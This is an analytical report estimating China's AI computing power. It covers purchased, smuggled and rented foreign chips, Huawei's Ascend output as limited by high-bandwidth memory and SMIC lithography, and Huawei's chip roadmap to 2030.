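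A country whose government tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Stan. Governments that want to attract data centres therefore have a reason to check who the customers are.

### Foreign chips that China bought legally

The foreign chips that China already bought legally are the easiest source of foreign computing power to estimate, because there are sales records. Zakaria uses Epoch AI's data and company filings to count the foreign chips that Chinese customers have bought since 2020, then converts them to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed.

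| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The A100 is the main source of uncertainty because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide. Zakaria does not subtract chips that have since failed, and some of the A100s are now six years old.

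The H20 makes this stock much more useful for serving models than for training them. It does arithmetic at only 15% of an H100's speed but has about 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model generates its answer (decode). Measured by bandwidth, China's H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. An H20 also has the same memory bandwidth as Huawei's 950DT, so a lab with enough H20s needs domestic chips less for generating answers than for pretraining.

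### Licensed H200s

Far fewer H200s have reached China than the January rule could allow. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the rule's cap of half the American volume would permit between 787,000 and one million. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January. One million H200s would have given Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could produce in 2026.

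The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if China received three million H200s in 2026, its own annual production could not match them until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress thinks the rule permits about a third of that number.

The condition about American supply could reduce the number further. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that selling the H200s in Nvidia's inventory, up to about 950,000 at the time, would delay American orders. Making new H200s could delay them, because the H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's newer B200. Producing 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. If BIS applies the condition strictly, it could approve sales from stock and refuse those that need new production.

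BIS has also reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), which would still be a large cluster for a Chinese lab. At 30% MFU, 75,000 H200s could complete a run of LongCat-2.0's size in about five days, but a run on the scale estimated for GPT-6 Astra would take about 16 months.

Deliveries were slow to start. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Sales picked up in the following quarter, which ended on 25 October. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 per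 chip, this would be at most about 89,000 H200s:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

The real number is lower if the total includes other equipment. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

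The Chinese government has also kept H200s out. After Trump's announcement in December 2025, officials asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports. In early March, Nvidia paused production for China while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Kok and colleagues cite a November Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

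At $27,000 each, those 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Most of them therefore cannot be part of those sales, and public figures do not account for the difference. If Beijing admitted them, China's legal stock of foreign chips, measured in H100-equivalents, would more than double. Licensed sales are small because both governments have restricted them, and they could grow quickly if both eased their restrictions.

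### Smuggled chips

Researchers use court cases, news reports and assumptions about how many shipments go undetected to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China. For 2024, Zakaria uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. Zakaria assumes that most were H100s or H200s and counts each chip as one H100-equivalent.

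For 2025 he ran his own Monte Carlo simulation. The program picked a value for each uncertain quantity from a range he considered plausible, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. He expected a higher total than in 2024 partly because buyers could now get Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and partly because the United States had stopped H20 sales.

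The estimate cannot be very precise because it depends heavily on which cases become public. Zakaria's median was 240,000 H100-equivalents until news emerged of an alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. He then raised the minimum in his simulation, which increased the median by 30%, or 72,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimates for the two years add up to about 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Zakaria adds the low ends of the two annual estimates, and then the high ends, to get a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. If the errors are independent, both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the 90% range should be narrower. Even so, smuggled chips could plausibly provide half as much computing power as the legal stock, or twice as much.

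The total may overstate how useful these chips are in a large cluster, because a cluster of thousands of chips needs regular repairs and Nvidia would not service them. Zakaria is unsure how well other engineers could do this work.

### Rented capacity

Renting gives Chinese labs access to chips they cannot legally import, including Blackwell systems in 72-chip racks. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, also reports that both companies have shifted towards data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably prefer these locations to the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

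Zakaria argues that long-distance delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. The technical argument is also weak, because most of the traffic in a training run stays between chips in the same data centre, so a slow connection to engineers in Beijing matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the article.

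Zakaria ran another simulation to estimate rented capacity. He began with known projects, the largest and most uncertain of which is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in the region and for data centres in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

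King gives a wider range for how much computing power Chinese companies rent, from about 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. To get the upper limit, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million, and then the chips that serve American frontier laboratories, which leaves about 11 million. A closer look at Nvidia's remaining customers lowers her estimate of what is available to rent to about 9 million. This is an upper limit because it assumes that Chinese companies rent every available chip. The lower limit is the total from reports of specific Chinese rentals, and King thinks the real figure is probably close to it.

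The Institute for Progress later projected that Chinese companies would be able to use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The projection predates the November rule. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the institute expected China's total computing power to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents over the same period. The share from rented chips would rise from 22% to 32%.

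Other estimates of the rented share are somewhat higher. Kok and colleagues report that Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, puts it at roughly 30%. Zakaria's medians give 36%. Zakaria and the Institute for Progress both arrive at about a million rented H100-equivalents, so their shares differ mostly because Zakaria's total, from earlier in 2026, is much lower.

### The channels together

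Zakaria's estimates give a range for each channel in the same unit, so readers can compare the channels directly. The estimates do not include the H200s that Nvidia sold in the autumn.

| Channel | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
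| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

As with the smuggled chips, the ends of the total's range match the sums of the low and high estimates, so the range probably overstates the uncertainty within Zakaria's method. But the method itself could be wrong, and he claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

One of two partial checks, Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, works from demand instead of supply. It estimates the computing power Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also reaches about 2.8 million. Corvino describes this approach as less precise, so the close match may be partly luck.

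The other check covers only chips inside China. A comment on Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, or half that if they counted 8-bit operations. Zakaria's estimates imply 1.8 million, which is close to the 16-bit figure.

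About 68% of the computing power in Zakaria's total comes from foreign-designed chips. The Institute for Progress puts the share from American designs at about 65% for 2027. So although Chinese companies have bought large numbers of domestic chips, foreign designs still supply most of the computing power available to them.

The November rule could reduce the rented part of this supply. If it ended all renting and nothing else changed, the Institute for Progress's projection for the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million H100-equivalents, still more than the 4.6 million projected for the end of 2026. The loss could be smaller, since BIS can grant licences and the rule exempts some uses. But the projection also includes imported and smuggled chips inside China, and those supplies could shrink too.

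Each Huawei Ascend 950 provides 0.5 H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies would need about 2 million of them to replace the million H100-equivalents they rent now, and 5.6 million to replace the amount projected for the end of 2027. Both figures assume that Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's.

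## How much AI computing power can China make for itself?

A country's output of AI computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the arithmetic speed, so its total output will be about 4% of Nvidia's. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits chip production, so forecasts of Chinese output depend mostly on how much HBM Huawei can get.

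### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOP/s. Most of the Huawei figures come from Epoch AI and from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

| Chip | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Process | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | none (0.75 at 16 bits) | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | TSMC and SMIC, 7 nm class | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | Early 2026 |
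| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | Late 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | TSMC, 4 nm class | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | TSMC, 4 nm class | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | TSMC, 3 nm class | Second half of 2026 |

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the 950, scores 8,000 on TPP, the performance measure in the export rules, down from about 12,000 for its predecessor, the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that most or all of the earlier dies may have come from TSMC in Taiwan. But TPP makes the 950 look worse than it is. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it does such work at its 16-bit speed of 0.75 petaFLOP/s, while the 950 reaches 1 petaFLOP/s. The 950 also supports Nvidia CUDA's programming style, in which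 a programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs many threads together. Earlier Ascend chips did not, so Nvidia software was harder to move to them.

The 950DT has barely reached customers. 罗夏 (2026), in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said the 950DT SuperPoD was still in testing in October, with volume deliveries due around the turn of the year, and that the 950PR was on sale in small numbers. The Ascend 950 SuperPoDs already in commercial use by September may therefore be early units or contain 950PRs.

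### Smaller dies and slower memory

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working chips out of SMIC. A factory prints many dies at once on a wafer, a round slice of silicon, and defects land on it at random. A larger die is more likely to catch one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies without a defect is:

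yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, a standard 300-millimetre wafer gives:

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Two-die chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 400 mm² (950) | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

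The smaller dies give about three and a half times as many chips per wafer. Each chip has a lower TPP, but the wafer's total is more than twice as high. SMIC does not publish its yields, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of die size. Huawei can also sell dies with small defects by switching off the affected cores. The 950PR design has 36 cores, but the chip comes with 32 or 28 of them working and reaches 0.92 or 0.80 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. Estimates that count every 950PR as half an H100 are therefore slightly too high.

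Huawei probably sells two versions of the 950 because HBM is scarce. In what appears to be a photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM, so Epoch AI thinks they are closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. CXMT could supply LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2026, when it was making very little HBM. Huawei put this slower memory in the 950PR, the version for prefill, and kept the HBM for the 950DT.

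It is not clear who makes the 950DT's memory. Huawei presents the memory as its own design, and Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that the company has not named a supplier.

### The other Chinese designers

Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, is Huawei's main domestic rival. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are on course to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Alibaba designs the Zhenwu accelerator and Baidu designs the Kunlun, and both companies run their chips in their own clouds. Hygon sells accelerators alongside its server processors. Moore Threads, founded by a former head of Nvidia's China business, makes graphics chips that also run AI models.

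Smaller companies are selling what they can make. According to a Reuters report that 罗夏 cites, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by supplying chips it had meant to use itself.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. If that share holds for 2026, Epoch's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei implies about 1.1 million for the whole country. Rivals such as Cambricon add less than their number suggests because they compete with Huawei for the same wafers and Chinese HBM.

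Chinese designers have gained market share much faster than they have gained production capacity. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Xu now says that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's own count, although he gave no percentage or method. The change is partly because Nvidia's legal sales in China have collapsed.

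### Lithography and wafers

SMIC prints circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. Its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while TSMC's most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres. To print finer details than one exposure allows, SMIC has to pattern the same layer in several steps. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error.

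Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-built ones until after 2030. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in September that China is still developing its own EUV equipment and relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects the gap to stay at roughly a factor of two until 2030.

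Poor density makes each chip weaker, but SMIC probably has enough wafers to make many more of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 at 7 nanometres and below, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year. At the illustrative 25 chips per wafer, they would need:

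1,070,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 43,000 wafers

That is less than one month's capacity, before losses in packaging. But Yu said in September that China's advanced chip factories could not meet the fast-growing demand, and that Ascend chips need the same kind of capacity as Huawei's phones. Patel and colleagues' estimate covers several processes, and N+3 may account for only a small part of it. Other designers also use the same factories. The supply of logic chips may therefore be tighter than this calculation suggests, even if memory runs out first.

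Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent about $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none in 2022. China can still import some machines that are good enough to make 7-nanometre chips. Patel and colleagues cite reports that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026.

### Memory, and the end of the foreign stock

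HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory. The manufacturer has to etch thousands of vertical channels through each die, thin the dies to a fraction of a millimetre and stack eight or more of them, and one bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack. CXMT had capacity for about 300,000 memory wafers a month at the end of 2025, but had equipped only a small part of it for HBM. According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, its HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In late November 2026, Downing reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

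Until now, Huawei has relied mostly on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total stock at 13 million, mostly from Samsung.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, that each holds 16 gigabytes, and that one in five chips fails during packaging. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip, and 610,000 910Cs:

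Stock: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Left for 2026: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000 chips

These stacks are too old and too small for the 950DT, so Huawei can only use them to make more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

The supply of foreign logic dies is running out as well. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained about 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of the export controls. They expected these dies to last until about mid-2026. They believe TSMC also makes the switch chips for Huawei's clusters and the ordinary processors that run alongside the Ascends. If so, a SuperPoD could depend on foreign factories even when all its Ascends are made in China.

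### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the memory it gets from each source and working out which chip that memory fits. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, with a 910C counted as 0.76 and a 950 as 0.5.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
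| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 862,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei reaches the top of its estimated range and Nvidia only the bottom. About two fifths of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory.

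In its figure for Chinese HBM, Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to finished chip, so a wafer that CXMT starts in August 2026 ends up in an Ascend chip only in 2027. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as rivals take more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. Finally, it assumes that Huawei ships the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. With 144 gigabytes each, the same memory would supply 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

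The estimate of smuggled memory is much weaker. Two companies that distribute Samsung products reported sharp rises in revenue, and analysts suspect they were selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats the extra revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. It calls this a scenario rather than a forecast. The estimate of 750,000 950PRs comes from a news report of Huawei's plans and may be too high, since Xu said in October that few had reached the market. If Huawei makes only half as many, its total falls to about 690,000 H100-equivalents.

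Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei's output would grow to just under a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. In 2026 the gap is nearly 200-fold, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11-fold, but its chips will do about 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, leaving a gap of about 100-fold.

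Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output, using only Chinese HBM, will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Why the estimates differ

Four groups of analysts reach very different totals for 2026, mostly because they differ on which memory to count. The table converts their chip counts to computing power using the same ratings as above.

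| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| Institute for Progress | – | – | about 250,000 (all Chinese makers) |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million |

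In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei would soon have only Chinese HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited memory. They considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading models, so they did not foresee that the 950PR might become half of Huawei's production.

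The Institute for Progress figure follows from its March estimate that a million H200s would give China four times as much computing power as its factories could make this year. Its later projection for 2027 implies about 3.1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips in use by the end of that year, which would be hard to reach at the production rate implied by the March estimate. The institute has probably either raised its production estimate since March or included many chips with foreign parts in its projection.

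The Council on Foreign Relations did not model memory. For its median estimate, it took the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumed further growth, then doubled every number to create a deliberately generous scenario. Even in that scenario, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

Official American estimates have been lower still. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, about a quarter of what Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei alone. Part of the difference may come from what counts as Chinese-made, since Huawei's Ascend chips with logic dies from TSMC are not made entirely in China.

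The market also points to a shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the chip was unavailable, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off sales abroad. In September, Reuters reported that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and that the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 since the start of the year. Reuters attributed the increases to the cost of HBM, which also pushed up Cambricon's prices.

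At about 7 yuan to the dollar, a 950DT would cost roughly $35,000, not the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Per dollar, a $40,000 B300 would then provide nearly six times as much 4-bit arithmetic and 1.75 times as much memory bandwidth. The two chips offer equal value for decode at Epoch AI's price, but the 950DT would be worse value at the quoted price, though final prices may differ from quotes. Chinese buyers may pay it anyway because they cannot legally import the B300.

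### Enough for a training run, too little for an industry

None of these shortages would stop Huawei's customers from training a model the size of LongCat-2.0. That takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 390,000 H100 chip-days at 30% utilisation. At Epoch AI's estimate, one year's Ascends could provide:

880,000 × 365 ≈ 321 million H100-equivalent chip-days

The run would use about 0.12% of that. Even if Huawei's clusters needed five times as many chip-days as a well-run Nvidia cluster, the run would use only 0.6%. Building a cluster of 50,000 Ascends would take about 3% of the year's chips.

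Research takes far more computing power. By the earlier estimate, a laboratory that trains one model of this size a year needs about 11,000 H100s for all its research, so ten such laboratories would need an eighth of Huawei's 2026 output. One laboratory on the scale estimated for GPT-6 Astra would need more than Huawei's entire output that year.

Serving models also takes chips, and the number needed grows with the number of users. In the earlier example of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with 256 users on each group of chips, a 950DT can generate at most about 660 tokens per second. At half that speed, all 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would generate about 9 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 90 million agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each, or one task a day for about 6% of China's population. The 910Cs could also generate tokens, and the 950PRs could process the prompts, but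 chips used this way would not be available for training.

Corvino estimates Chinese demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would need more than three years to produce that much computing power at its 2026 rate. Domestic chips can therefore support several large projects at once, but they cannot meet all of the country's needs.

### Huawei's plans to 2030

In April 2026, Huawei's slides still showed the Ascend 960 arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). In September, the company split the chip into two versions and moved both to earlier dates, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). The dates below for the 960 come from *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and the dates for the 970 and 980 come from *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (ABC News, 2026).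 Speeds are in petaFLOP/s.

| Chip | Planned date | 4-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 8 | – | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | 28 | 384 GB | – |
| 990 | 2030 | – | – | – |

The memory figures for the 960DT are from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Those for the 960PR and 980 are from HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026), and the 970's specifications are from Epoch AI.

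Before this change, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, to have 17.5 times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's best, the Ascend 950. Rubin is about 9 times as fast as the 960DT and a little over 4 times as fast as the 960PR, though the 960PR has only a ninth of Rubin's memory bandwidth. Huawei could therefore narrow the gap per chip sooner than forecast, if it delivers the new chips in volume after launching them.

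Better chips do not help much while the supply of HBM limits production. A 960DT can do twice as much arithmetic as a 96-gigabyte 950DT but needs three times as much HBM. If Huawei uses a fixed supply of HBM for 960DTs instead of these 950DTs, it makes a third as many chips, with a third less total arithmetic capacity and a fifth less total bandwidth.

The planned gains for the 970 depend mostly on packaging. Huawei wants it to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and each failure wastes more working dies and memory.

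Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of logic. The factory splits a circuit across two dies and joins them face to face at their copper pads, a process called hybrid bonding. This roughly doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip footprint. It also shortens the wires, because a signal can take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die, which allows a faster clock and lower power.

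Stacking could also ease the memory bandwidth limit on large dies. Data enters a conventional die through its edges. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the die's area, and so the arithmetic it can do, but only doubles the room for memory connections. Bonding memory directly onto the face of the logic die would let bandwidth grow with area.

Huawei is using folding in phone chips first. It reports that folding raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%, from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, while cutting power by 41% and raising the peak clock speed by 13%. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 990 to be the first AI chip to use the technique, in 2030. Stacked layers are much harder to cool in an AI chip, which uses hundreds of watts, than in a phone chip, which uses about 10.

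Yield is the other obstacle. If a factory bonds whole wafers, both dies in a pair have to be good. At the 70% yield in the earlier example, about half the pairs of phone chips work:

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

Dies of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12% at the same defect rate, so only about 1% of bonded pairs would work. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid much of this loss, but it requires placing each die separately with extreme precision.

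China has some advantages in stacking logic dies. Its packaging industry is large, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using dies with about twice the density of SMIC's best. If Nvidia and Huawei keep to their schedules, Huawei will adopt the technique two years after Nvidia, with weaker dies.

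### What could change the forecasts

Making more chips that don't use HBM would raise output soonest. Another 750,000 950PRs would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as Chinese HBM supports in all of 2026. At the illustrative yield, they would need about 30,000 SMIC wafers, or half a month's capacity. CXMT is also expanding its LPDDR line. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT began mass production on a new generation of its technology in September.

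But such chips generate answers slowly. A 950PR must perform 625 operations per byte read to be fully used, compared with 250 for a 950DT, so apart from prefill it is perhaps suited only to the large matrix multiplications in training.

Huawei's 960PR probably uses a non-HBM design similar to the 950PR's, although Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would use slower memory after the 950PR. Both chips have 12.5 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory, compared with about 28 to 42 for Huawei's DT versions. The 960PR would also have four times the 950PR's 4-bit speed. If Huawei can make it in large numbers from late 2027, a forecast that counts only HBM will miss much of the company's output.

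CXMT could also expand HBM production faster than expected. It plans to use only about a tenth of its memory wafers for HBM at the end of 2026, and Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's capacity. Equipment and experience limit how fast CXMT can expand. It stockpiled tools before the 2024 controls and can still buy some important ones from Japan, so tighter controls on equipment would affect HBM production more than further limits on finished chips. Ordinary memory is also selling well, which gives CXMT less reason to expand HBM quickly.

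In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, giving them 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and at least four times Corvino's estimate of China's current needs. Those needs will have grown by 2030, so Huawei might not meet them, but it could supply a large industry while remaining far behind Nvidia.

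Smuggling HBM is less promising. If Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply that Epoch AI expects it to have in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion and be very hard to hide.

Better yields would help most at the bottleneck, which for now is HBM. Fewer ruined stacks would mean more Ascends. Improvements at SMIC will matter more once memory is plentiful, because Huawei will then want larger logic dies per gigabyte of memory. Forecasts could also prove too high. Huawei could make fewer chips in 2027 than in 2026 if rivals take more of CXMT's memory, smuggling becomes harder or the 950DT's packaging goes badly, because nothing will replace the foreign stock it is now using up.

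## Have trillion-parameter models been trained on Chinese chips?

Meituan reports that it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. No independent party has verified this, but the published details are consistent with each other and suggest that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C. Most other large models associated with Chinese hardware use it for only part of the work, usually running the trained model.

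| Model | Total parameters | Pretraining | Post-training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, May 2025) | 718 billion | Ascend | Ascend | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | Nvidia, according to press reports | Nvidia, according to press reports; later Ascend, by other engineers | Nvidia and Ascend |
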